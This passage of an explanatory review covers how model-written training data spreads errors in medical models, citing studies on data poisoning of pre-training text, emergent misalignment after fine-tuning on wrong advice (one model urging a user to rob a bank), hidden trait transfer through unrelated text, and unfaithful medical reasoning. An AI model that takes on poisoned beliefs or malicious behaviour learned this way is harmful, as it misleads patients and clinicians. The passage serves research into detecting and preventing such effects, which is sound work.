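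The tasks were lists and database queries, which involve no specialist knowledge. The planted error closest to a factual mistake changed one digit in an SQL query, so that it returned two results instead of one. Students trained with forward KL made this error about as often as the teacher, while those trained with reverse KL made it in none of 1,700 samples. Students picked up longer errors only in part. One teacher sometimes replaced a product's ID with a particular invented one, ten tokens long. Its forward-KL students did not use the real ID in 12% of their answers, but they never wrote the teacher's invented one. A false medical claim also takes many tokens, so students might not pick it up through on-policy training as easily as a missing list item.

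In a separate mathematics run with about 57 times as much training, students trained with reverse KL adopted most of the teacher's typical phrases, including some that had not appeared in their own earlier answers. The delay may therefore be short in training runs of realistic length.

In the short runs, for every forward-KL student that had picked up the error, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL version that did the task about as well or better and made the error much less often. They did not test whether reverse KL also delays rare good behaviour. The formula is the same for good and bad behaviour, so a student that never mentions eGFR might be just as slow to learn to mention it from a good teacher.

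### Small doses of wrong medical text

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues varied the amount of false medical text in a model's pre-training data. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write the misinformation and placed it in the Pile, a large collection of training text. In some versions, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one medical field, such as neurosurgery. Models trained on these versions were more likely to repeat the misinformation and also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

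When the researchers then lowered the share of false training data to 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model trained on clean data is wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports the change instead, a 4.8% rise in harmful completions at the same share.

The dose seems tiny because it is measured as a share of all the training data. In a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million, and if they all concern a few topics, they may be a large part of the training data on those topics. In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, three with the obsolete metformin rule are only 0.003%, but they may be the only ones about patients near the threshold. A data set with a low overall error rate can therefore have a high error rate on a rare topic.

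The altered models scored about as well as the unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks, so standard tests did not reveal the false material. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that models that had learned wrong recommendations through fine-tuning also scored about the same as before on three common sets of medical questions. A likely reason is that each benchmark has few questions on any one topic, so a model can be wrong about a drug and lose hardly any points.

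Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen answers without using another language model to judge them. Their program picks out medical terms and checks the stated relations between them against a knowledge graph, a database of validated links between things such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that reflects both missed errors and false alarms. Together, the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

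This kind of check can catch an error that the teacher and the judge model both accept, because the graph doesn't depend on what either model has learned. But the check is only as detailed and current as the graph's entries. If the graph recorded only that poor kidney function can rule out metformin, without a measurement or a threshold, both the 1994 and 2016 rules would pass.

### Bad advice can change more than the advice

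Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, and three sets of answers to them, one correct, one with obvious mistakes and one with subtle mistakes. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set.

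The copies trained on wrong answers often gave unethical or illegal advice on other subjects. One trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and they are also harder to notice and filter out.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is that a model learns to imitate characters in pre-training, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes wrong advice more likely, so training on wrong advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. Their evidence comes from a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. When they amplified this pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they suppressed it in the fine-tuned copies, such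 answers became rarer.

To find what share of wrong answers causes this, they mixed correct and subtly wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health, and 75% for code. The internal pattern was already stronger at 5%, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

Studies of other models have found large effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to non-medical prompts 26.8% of the time. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's share of misaligned answers rose from under 5% to over 40% after it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

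Adding good data can hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of bad security advice and harmless examples. They looked fine on the standard test, but when prompts had a beginner framing, they gave more misaligned answers as the share of bad advice rose.

Training on good data can also reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o copy that had become misaligned through insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its malicious answers, and correct health advice worked almost as well. However, the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that good general data may improve a specialist model's overall behavior without correcting the particular errors it learned.

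A judge model can cause the same harm without writing any training text. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a judge that rewarded inaccurate answers, and o3-mini also became misaligned in several fields.

The wrong answers in these experiments were deliberate. A teacher that tries to answer correctly but sometimes applies an old guideline produces a smaller share of errors, and those errors probably sound less like something a malicious character would say. A few outdated answers about metformin are much more likely to make a student wrong about metformin than to change its general behaviour.

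### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A physician who read all of the wrong health advice could spot the errors. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up traits from text in which a reader would find nothing wrong, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was then more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

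Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' common origin. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's under certain conditions. The student can then acquire the teacher's other distinctive traits, even if the training text doesn't mention them. The researchers found no transfer between models that started from different weights, so a shared base model seemed to be necessary.

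That conclusion now looks too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested more combinations and found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. For other settings, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on transfer between different models as mixed.

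The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on while the model's original weights stay fixed. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 12.9% with none. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

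A teacher can pass on a preference through ordinary text as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters kept only faithful paraphrases. Preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points in students that trained on unrelated text, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. On-policy training with reverse KL may not prevent this either. Li and colleagues cite a study by Askin and colleagues (2026) in which it passed on subliminal misalignment more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning did.

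Filtering the training text by its content can't remove a trait that the text doesn't express. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods for finding such traits require developers to know in advance which trait to look for. Developers can still record which model wrote each example and test that model directly.

None of these studies passed on a specialist fact in this way. An outdated drug rule is much more likely to reach a student through answers that state it, and specialist pipelines often use a teacher and a student from different developers, where the evidence for hidden transfer is weakest. Testing the teacher is also worthwhile for finding ordinary errors. A specialist who asks the teacher about twenty recently revised guidelines before it writes any data may find a systematic error that would otherwise appear in hundreds of examples.

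### From a student's errors back to its training data

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, looked for the source of a finished student's mistakes rather than planting errors in the teacher. The student was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 2,274 conversations about studying abroad, all written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Automatic checks found that every conversation had the right structure and none was a duplicate, but they did not check facts.

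On 50 test questions, a judge model from a different family preferred the original Mistral's answer 46% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% of the time. The fine-tuned model's answers were more similar to the reference answers, which Gemini had also written. A developer who measured only similarity would have concluded that the training had worked.

The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 questions. Hosen compared the most sensitive of these answers with official sources and found four in which the fine-tuned model stated something false and the original did not. It claimed that Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general graduate admission test. It described how to apply for a Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, which offers no such degree, and listed scholarships for Brazilian students in Bangladesh that Hosen could not confirm. It also told international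 students in Australia that they could join Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after six months. They generally can't, and their visas require them to have Overseas Student Health Cover.

Hosen then found errors of the same kind in the training data. Gemini wrote in one answer that international students might be eligible for Medicare after more than 12 months in Australia. Another answer included Brazil in the Commonwealth Scholarships, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth. Others gave entry requirements for degrees that don't exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School. Some of these errors began in the questions. A program had filled templates with random combinations of degrees and universities, and Gemini answered as if the degrees were real.

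Hosen had a judge model check a random sample of 40 training answers for factual errors, using external sources for contested claims. It found a clear error in 11 answers (28%) and a clear or probable one in 16 (40%). With one judge and so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 55%. Both estimates are above the 25% share of wrong health advice at which Wang and colleagues saw wider changes, but an answer with one false detail is different from deliberately bad advice, and Hosen did not test for such changes.

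The match between the student's errors and the data suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data caused them. If a quarter or more of several thousand answers contain errors, a search will often find something similar to any given mistake. The Medicare case is the most convincing because the student repeated a specific false premise, that a period of residence makes international students eligible, and changed only the number of months. The audit also covered only questions on which the judge had scored the two models differently, so it could easily miss mistakes that both made.

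A more conclusive test, which Hosen identifies, would compare the two models on questions whose nearest training examples are known to be correct. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy on those questions too, wrong training answers can't be the whole explanation.

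## A medical experiment: better answers, less accurate reasoning

A student model's explanations can become less accurate in training even when the teacher's explanations are fairly good. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical explanations from a much larger one. The student then answered more exam questions correctly, but a judge model found errors in half of the steps in its explanations, up from less than a third before training.

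The questions came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two explanations for each of 10,178 training questions. The researchers used rejection sampling, keeping an explanation only if it ended with the correct option. After five failed attempts in a row, they showed the teacher the correct option and asked it to reason towards that answer, which produced 870 of the explanations (4.3%). They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on all 20,356 explanations.

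The reasoning check covered 1,273 test questions, with one explanation per question each from the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. Each explanation was split into steps, usually numbered items or paragraphs. The judge model, Kimi-K2.6, was given the question, the correct answer and a single step, and marked the step correct, wrong or uncertain. It was told to ignore tone, fluency and signs of confidence. Because it was never given the rest of the explanation, a persuasive overall argument couldn't influence it.

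On a test question about the kidneys, the student chose the correct option, D, both before and after training. It also discussed option C both times, and before training that step was correct. After training, it mistook a reduced ability to dilute urine for a reduced ability to concentrate it, which is the opposite fault. A patient whose kidneys can't dilute urine retains water, and the sodium in the blood can fall dangerously low, so doctors often restrict fluids. A patient whose kidneys can't concentrate urine loses water and may need more of it. The judge and two clinical experts all marked the step as wrong, but a program that compared only the chosen option with the key would have given the student full marks.

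### More right answers and more wrong steps

The table shows the main results. For majority-vote accuracy, the student answered each question 64 times, and the most frequent option counted as its answer. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. All rates of wrong steps exclude steps marked uncertain.

| | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
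|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote accuracy | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Wrong steps, judge model | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps, expert 1 | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Wrong steps, expert 2 | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

When the researchers averaged the judge's results by question, so that long explanations didn't count for more than short ones, the increase in the error rate was 16.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7). The explanations also became shorter, from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0. By the judge's counts, wrong steps per explanation rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The error rate therefore rose more because explanations had fewer correct steps than because they had more wrong ones.

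The two clinical experts independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written a step or how the judge had marked it. They found increases of 13.0 and 12.9 points. They agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.556. One expert marked 53 of the trained student's steps as wrong and the other marked 56. Few of these errors were trivial, as 48 and 54 of them, respectively, were medically false or clinically critical. Because the steps answered exam questions, the audit can't show how often such errors would harm a patient. A confusion about kidney function may do nothing in the discussion of a rejected option but could be dangerous in advice about fluids.

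Most of the extra right answers came from questions that the student could almost answer already. On 196 questions, the correct option had been the runner-up in the vote, and training made it the winner on 123 of them. Across the whole test, the student went from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. Close votes can change with only a few different answers. If the correct option has 30 of the 64 votes and a wrong one has 34, moving three votes to the correct option makes it the winner. The share of individual answers that were correct therefore rose by only 4.7 points, about half as much as majority-vote accuracy.

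The explanations got worse on both easy and hard questions. On the 951 questions where the correct option had won the vote before training, the rate of wrong steps rose by 15.1 points.

### Why the student did worse than its teacher

The student's error rate rose from 30.6% to almost three times the teacher's 17.3%. Simple copying would have lowered it towards the teacher's rate. In the experiments with planted errors, students that trained on their teacher's text ended up with roughly the teacher's error rate.

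Jiang and colleagues think the cause is that an answer determines little about its explanation. The answer is a single letter, but the explanation makes many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and reasons for excluding the other options. The letter can be right even when several of those claims are wrong. A capable student can learn from the teacher which option to favour and how an expert's explanation sounds. For example, an expert might write that a disease is unlikely because a certain blood value would be raised. The student learns to write sentences of this form, but may fill in the wrong value for a disease it knows little about.

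Other research shows that accurate answers and accurate reasoning steps don't always go together in training. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on questions with correct answers but deliberately wrong reasoning steps. They built the steps with fixed rules, so they needed no judge. The wrong steps did not consistently make the models' answers less accurate, and correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems.

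The student's lack of knowledge may also do harm more directly. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning, and the more of them they learn, the more they hallucinate about things they already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces much of this to interference, in which learning a new fact damages the memory of similar ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes another cause of hallucination, which is that training a model on claims beyond its knowledge encourages it to guess. DeepSeek's explanations probably contained many facts that Qwen3-8B didn't know, so any of these effects could have contributed. Jiang and colleagues did not test for them and say the cause during training remains unresolved.

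A comparison with a weaker teacher fits the idea of a knowledge gap. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on explanations by Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. The student's majority-vote accuracy and rate of wrong steps both rose less than with DeepSeek as the teacher, to 78.8% and 41.1%. In a separate test on 500 questions, 31.5% of Qwen3-14B's own steps were marked wrong, almost twice DeepSeek's rate. Its student may have had a lower rate of wrong steps than DeepSeek's because Qwen3-14B's explanations relied on fewer facts that the student lacked. The two teachers also differ in other ways, such as writing style, so this is only a plausible explanation.

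Explanations that the teacher wrote after seeing the answer made up only 4.3% of the training data, but they seem to account for about a quarter of the increase in wrong steps. When the researchers retrained the student without them, the increase fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points on 500 questions. An effect this large is plausible, since the teacher had to justify answers it had repeatedly failed to find. However, the researchers trained each student only once, so part of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The weaker teacher also wrote a larger share of its explanations after seeing the answer (11.0%), yet its student got worse by less.

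### Larger students, other families and Mistral-7B

The next table compares five students on 500 MedQA questions each, with one answer per question. All five trained on DeepSeek's explanations, but the Llama and Mistral students used slightly different training settings.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
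| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Every student answered more questions correctly, but all except Mistral-7B made more wrong steps. The larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy in their explanations than the 8B model, but Qwen3-32B did no better than Qwen3-14B in this respect.

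Jiang and colleagues attribute Mistral's improvement to its low starting point. Before training, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and more than half of its steps were wrong. The teacher's explanations taught it some of what it needed to do the task at all, and this benefit outweighed any harm.

The error rates after training support this. The three smallest students began at about 30%, 31% and 57% but ended between 45% and 50%. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models had lower error rates after training, falling from 50% to 38% to 31%. Only Mistral's error rate improved with training. It looks as if training replaced each student's way of explaining with the teacher's, and the student's knowledge then determined how many of the new claims were true.

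Mistral's improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. After training, the judge marked 14.9% of Mistral's steps as uncertain, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were wrong, Mistral's error rate would be about 57%, the same as before training. Few of Mistral's explanations had numbered steps, which also made them harder to split consistently into steps.

Other experiments have found similar improvements in students that started out weak at a task. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on clinical, legal and industrial cases that required reasoning from evidence to a mechanism to a conclusion. The model initially reached the right conclusion in 37.6% of cases. Imitating a teacher's reasoning raised that to 68.2% and doubled the share of cases in which every step was valid, from 26.3% to 52.6%. The same model can therefore reason better or worse after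 distillation, depending on how well it already does the task and on the quality of the training data. Zhang and colleagues' teacher revised its reasoning until every step passed a check against the field's written rules, whereas Jiang and colleagues' teacher only had to reach the right answer.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a comparable gain for Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. After it was fine-tuned on about 40,000 medical questions with model-written reasoning, the share of its reasoning steps that agreed with medical textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%, although each step contributed less to finding the answer. But a low starting point doesn't guarantee improvement, since Mistral-7B was also the student in Hosen's study-abroad experiment and learned false claims there after training on data with many factual errors.

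Studies that compare different models, instead of one student before and after training, also support the main result, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of distillation because the models can differ in other ways. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found many more hallucinations in models fine-tuned on long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 than in ordinary instruction-following models of the same size. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, also found that distillation alone introduces hallucinations.

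### Medical and non-medical questions

The student trained on MedQA also gave worse explanations on other medical tests. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its accuracy did not improve (59.6% before, 59.4% after), but the share of wrong steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On MedBullets5, a set of harder clinical cases, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, and the share of passages with an error rose from 65.5% to 78.4%. Each passage could contain several claims, so these error rates are not comparable with the others.

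Outside medicine, the researchers trained separate students on mathematics and school science. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, training raised the student's share of correct answers from 92.6% to 94.6%. The share of wrong reasoning steps showed no clear change: it fell from 9.2% to 8.6% over all steps, but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to short explanations that are closely tied to the answer, and to a student with little left to gain.

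The problem probably exists in mathematics too, on a much smaller scale. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training hardly changed the student's accuracy (92.4% to 92.6%), but the share of wrong reasoning steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The researchers treat this as a boundary case because the teacher's rate, 8.8%, was higher than the student's before training. Still, as in medicine, the trained student did worse than its teacher and worse than it had before training. The judge was uncertain about 13.5% of the trained student's steps, but counting all of them as correct leaves an increase of 3.1 points.

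### How much depends on the judge

A judge model that can see the correct answer might mark a sensible suggestion as wrong because it turned out not to be the diagnosis. When Kimi judged 500 questions without seeing the answers, the increase in errors was still 14.2 points, so this bias explains little of the overall result. It matters more for steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses. The error rate in those steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8% when the answer was visible, but only from 33.2% to 43.3% when it was hidden, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

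The style of the explanations and how they were split made little difference to Kimi's verdicts either. When the researchers had Kimi reverse the usual styles, rewriting the earlier explanations as flowing prose and the later ones as numbered outlines, the increase was 18.6 points. Kimi both rewrote and judged the steps, so this test isn't fully independent. The increase was 13.4 points when all explanations were split into groups of sentences and 15.2 points when they were split into passages of fixed length.

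Two smaller judge models give weaker support. On 500 questions, GLM-4-32B found an increase from 9.7% to 17.3%, and Hunyuan-A13B found an increase from 18.2% to 26.0%, but they marked more than half of the steps as uncertain. If all of those steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. The two judges also agreed only moderately on the steps they had in common (kappa 0.434), though the increase was 9.8 points on the steps where they gave the same verdict. Confident wording alone can also make a judge report more errors. When GLM's instructions did not tell it to ignore style, it found an increase of 14.3 points instead of 7.7.

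Every judge and both experts found that the reasoning became less accurate after training, so the direction of the change is well supported. The true error rate is unknown, because estimates for the trained student range from 17% to 50% depending on the judge, and the experts put it at about 36%. These rates count a whole step as wrong if it contains one false claim, so the share of individual claims that are false may be lower.

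### What a check of final answers would conclude

Developers who checked only final answers would see a clear success, because the student became more accurate and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. They would have no reason to read the explanations, and a quick look might not worry them, because the student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before. Steps with these words were still about 24 points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, but both kinds of step had become less reliable.

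Keeping only explanations that end in the right answer doesn't solve the problem. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of wrong steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If developers used this student to teach another model and applied rejection sampling to its explanations for the test questions, they would keep 943 of the 1,273 explanations. By Kimi's grading, 40.5% of the steps in those explanations would be wrong, compared with 50.3% in all 1,273.

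Checking the reasoning steps can help much more if the checker has something reliable to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues found that 19.1% of their student's correct conclusions relied on at least one demonstrably invalid step. They then had the teacher use written rules for the field to find the first wrong step in each of the student's attempts, and trained the student to continue correctly from that point. The share fell to 4.4%, compared with 15.8% when the teacher relied on its own judgement instead of the rules. The method can only catch errors that the rules cover, so someone has to write the rules first.

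Wrong steps would matter less if nobody relied on them, and it isn't clear how much the model relies on its own. Jiang and colleagues stopped the explanations at various points and measured which answer the student favoured. Before it had written any explanation, the trained student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the untrained student. It also settled on that answer later in the explanation. This is evidence that the trained student doesn't simply pick an answer and then invent a justification, but it doesn't show that the written steps caused the answer.

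Xu, Gao and colleagues tested this more directly in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026). They edited the medical questions given to 14 models and the models' explanations, for instance by reversing the severity of a symptom. 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits changed neither the model's reasoning nor its answer. Corrupting the explanations didn't change accuracy either. A physician who reads a model's explanation to decide whether to trust its answer may therefore be checking text that had little to do with how the model reached that answer.

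The trained student is the better model for a product that shows only the chosen option. If physicians read the explanations, or another model trains on them, the product's developers also need to know how many of the reasoning steps are true.

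## What experts find in model-written medical and scientific training data

The most direct way to find out how much of a training set is true is to have specialists read some of it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did this on a small scale for MeditronFO, and they published the prompts and training examples along with the results. Their teacher model was gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model whose weights OpenAI has released. The corpus has four parts:

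| Part | Examples | Source of the questions | Source of the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | 195,538 | People | People |
| New questions in the same style | 184,540 | Teacher | Teacher |
| Questions about guidelines | 129,767 | Teacher, from 14,192 guidelines | Teacher, with the guideline in view |
| New patient cases | 24,043 | Teacher, imitating clinicians' cases | None |

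The teacher also wrote the answers in all four parts, so the students never trained on an answer written by a physician.

### What the eight-attempt filter can detect

The pipeline drops a multiple-choice question if the teacher misses the correct option in all eight attempts. This removed 8.4% of the public questions, 7.7% of the new ones and 8.2% of those about guidelines.

The filter checks the teacher's answers to the public questions against answers from people. For the new questions, it checks them only against the teacher's own earlier choices, because the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, chose the "correct" option when it wrote each question. Passing the filter therefore doesn't show that an answer is true. If the teacher treats the 1994 metformin rule as correct, it will write that rule into the question and then confirm it at the first attempt. The guideline questions have some outside support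 if the guideline is current and the teacher read it correctly.

In a consistency test, the teacher contradicted its own earlier answer on 6.3% of the new questions, choosing the same other option in every recorded attempt. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from another developer, never chose the supposedly correct option on 7.2% of them. Many of the dropped questions were probably faulty, although the two models may have missed different ones.

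The filter is also lenient, because a question passes if just one of the teacher's eight attempts matches the option marked correct. If that option is actually wrong and the teacher picks it with probability p at each attempt, the question passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 57% at p = 10%. Each question that passes this way adds an explanation that argues for the wrong option to the training set. Open-ended questions and patient cases have no correct option to match, so their answers were added without this filter.

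### Sixty items and one clinician

One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected 10. Two judge models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, then checked the same items. An item could have several problems.

| Problem | Clinician (95% confidence interval) | Also found by Gemini | Also found by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 10, or 16.7% (9–28%) | 5 | 3 |
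| Factual error | 6, or 10.0% (5–20%) | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4, or 6.7% (3–16%) | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucination | 4, or 6.7% (3–16%) | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected overall | 10, or 16.7% (9–28%) | 9 | 8 |

Each judge found half of the factual errors and a quarter of the hallucinations. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 81% for factual errors and from 5% to 70% for hallucinations. The audit also depends on one clinician's opinion, and a second clinician might have rejected different items.

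The judges did better as a crude screen. When any low score counted as a warning, Gemini flagged nine of the ten rejected items and Gemma flagged eight, though often without identifying the fault. Gemini also flagged 17 of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted, and Gemma flagged 11. By the filtering formula given earlier, removing everything Gemini flagged would have cut the share of bad items from 16.7% to about 3%, but it would also have removed a third of the good ones. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did not filter the corpus this way and suggest it for future work.

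They regenerated answers that had been cut off and began dropping questions for which the teacher never reached the correct option. No clinician audited the final version. Gemini flagged 12.2% of items in a sample of that version (9.8–14.7%), and Gemma flagged 9.7% (7.5–12.0%). Gemini had flagged 43% of the clinician's 60 items by the same rule, so the repairs probably helped. Part of the drop comes from public questions, which were in the later sample but not in the clinician's.

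These flags can't replace an error rate measured by an expert. Gemini flagged factual errors in 26% of the new patient cases, while Gemma flagged them in 8%. Both flagged errors more often in the guideline questions (14.0% and 13.1%) than in the new exam-style ones (9.5% and 6.5%). The guideline questions may contain more errors, or the judges may be flagging guidelines that differ from their training data. A clinician with the guideline at hand could settle this for a few dozen items in an afternoon.

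### What four clinicians changed in the prompts

Before the teacher model generated the final data, four clinicians read its early questions and rewrote its instructions. Their experience included humanitarian response, infectious disease, primary care, pediatrics and surgery.

The clinicians objected to problems that an error count would miss. The original prompt told the teacher model to avoid outdated treatments, but in a poorly equipped clinic an older drug may be the right choice. It also required questions to be evidence-based, which makes sense only for answers, since patients ask about all sorts of things. The clinicians had the teacher describe the setting and the course of the illness in more detail. They also excluded low-quality guideline sources and removed phrasing that assumed a US hospital.

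The change about outdated treatments may have a drawback, because the final prompts no longer explicitly warn against them. The prompt for new exam-style questions still specifies standard care and established medical consensus, but a teacher model that mistakes the 1994 rule for current consensus could follow that instruction and still use the rule. A narrower instruction could distinguish old drugs that still work from old safety limits that regulators have withdrawn. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call the review essential, but they don't report training a student model on data from the original prompts, so the size of the review's benefit is unknown.

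### What the students gained and lost

The researchers fine-tuned six general models on the corpus. The table shows the change in each model's scores, in percentage points. In HealthBench, a judge model scores free-text answers against criteria that physicians wrote. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about format.

| Student | Four medical exams | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length | IFEval |
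|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +5.3 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −20.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.9 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.6 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −20.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.2 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −5.5 |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.2 | +15.3 | +8.0 | −17.6 |
| Apertus-8B | +3.3 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −31.4 |

Three students clearly improved on the exams, although much of OLMo's gain came from putting its answers in a format the scoring program could read. With a program that accepted more formats, its gain was 1.7 points. All the students wrote longer answers after training. Subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 removes about half of the largest HealthBench gains and turns two of the others into losses. The four students that improved most on HealthBench seem to have learned more of the teacher's thoroughness than its knowledge, since their completeness rose by 19 to 32 points and their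 accuracy by only 4 to 7.

The questions written by people contributed most to the exam results. Apertus-70B gained 3.5 points from these public questions alone, about two-thirds of what it gained from the full corpus. Removing any one of the three model-written parts changed its exam average by about a point or less. This comparison favours the public questions, because three of the four exams come from the same collections. The model-written data did help in comparisons of free-text answers to clinicians' cases.

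To test the choice of teacher, the researchers had Qwen3.8-27B answer the same questions. The Apertus-70B student then scored 1.9 points lower on the exams than with the original teacher, but 1.2 higher on HealthBench and 6.8 higher on IFEval. They trained each version twice, and the exam difference was only 0.8 points in the second runs. The loss in instruction following therefore depends partly on the teacher's style, while the effect on medical knowledge is close to the variation between training runs. Because gpt-oss-120b had still written the new questions and their correct options, the comparison can't show how its mistakes in them affected the student.

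### A model in place of the clinicians

For free-text answers, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built an automated preference test called AutoMOOVE. It imitates MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians write deliberately tricky cases and choose between two models' answers. In AutoMOOVE, three judge models choose by majority vote. Each judge compares every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the result is a tie if its choice changes.

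The researchers compared these verdicts with clinicians' choices on 576 pairs of answers on which every clinician had agreed. The three-judge vote matched the clinicians on 74.8% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.564, or 0.718 without ties. But these pairs make up fewer than half of the 1,325 that at least two clinicians reviewed. On all 1,325, the best single judge, Gemma-4-31B, had a kappa of 0.361 with the clinicians' prevailing choice. An individual clinician had a kappa of 0.309 with the others, so the judge was about as useful as one more clinician on a question that divides clinicians.

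Agreement was weakest on safety, where Gemma's kappa was 0.311, compared with 0.574 to 0.606 on the other four criteria, such as clinical soundness. Clinicians also agreed poorly with one another about which answer was safer (kappa 0.306). A developer will therefore learn little from this test about whether a student model has become safer, and not much more from a single physician.

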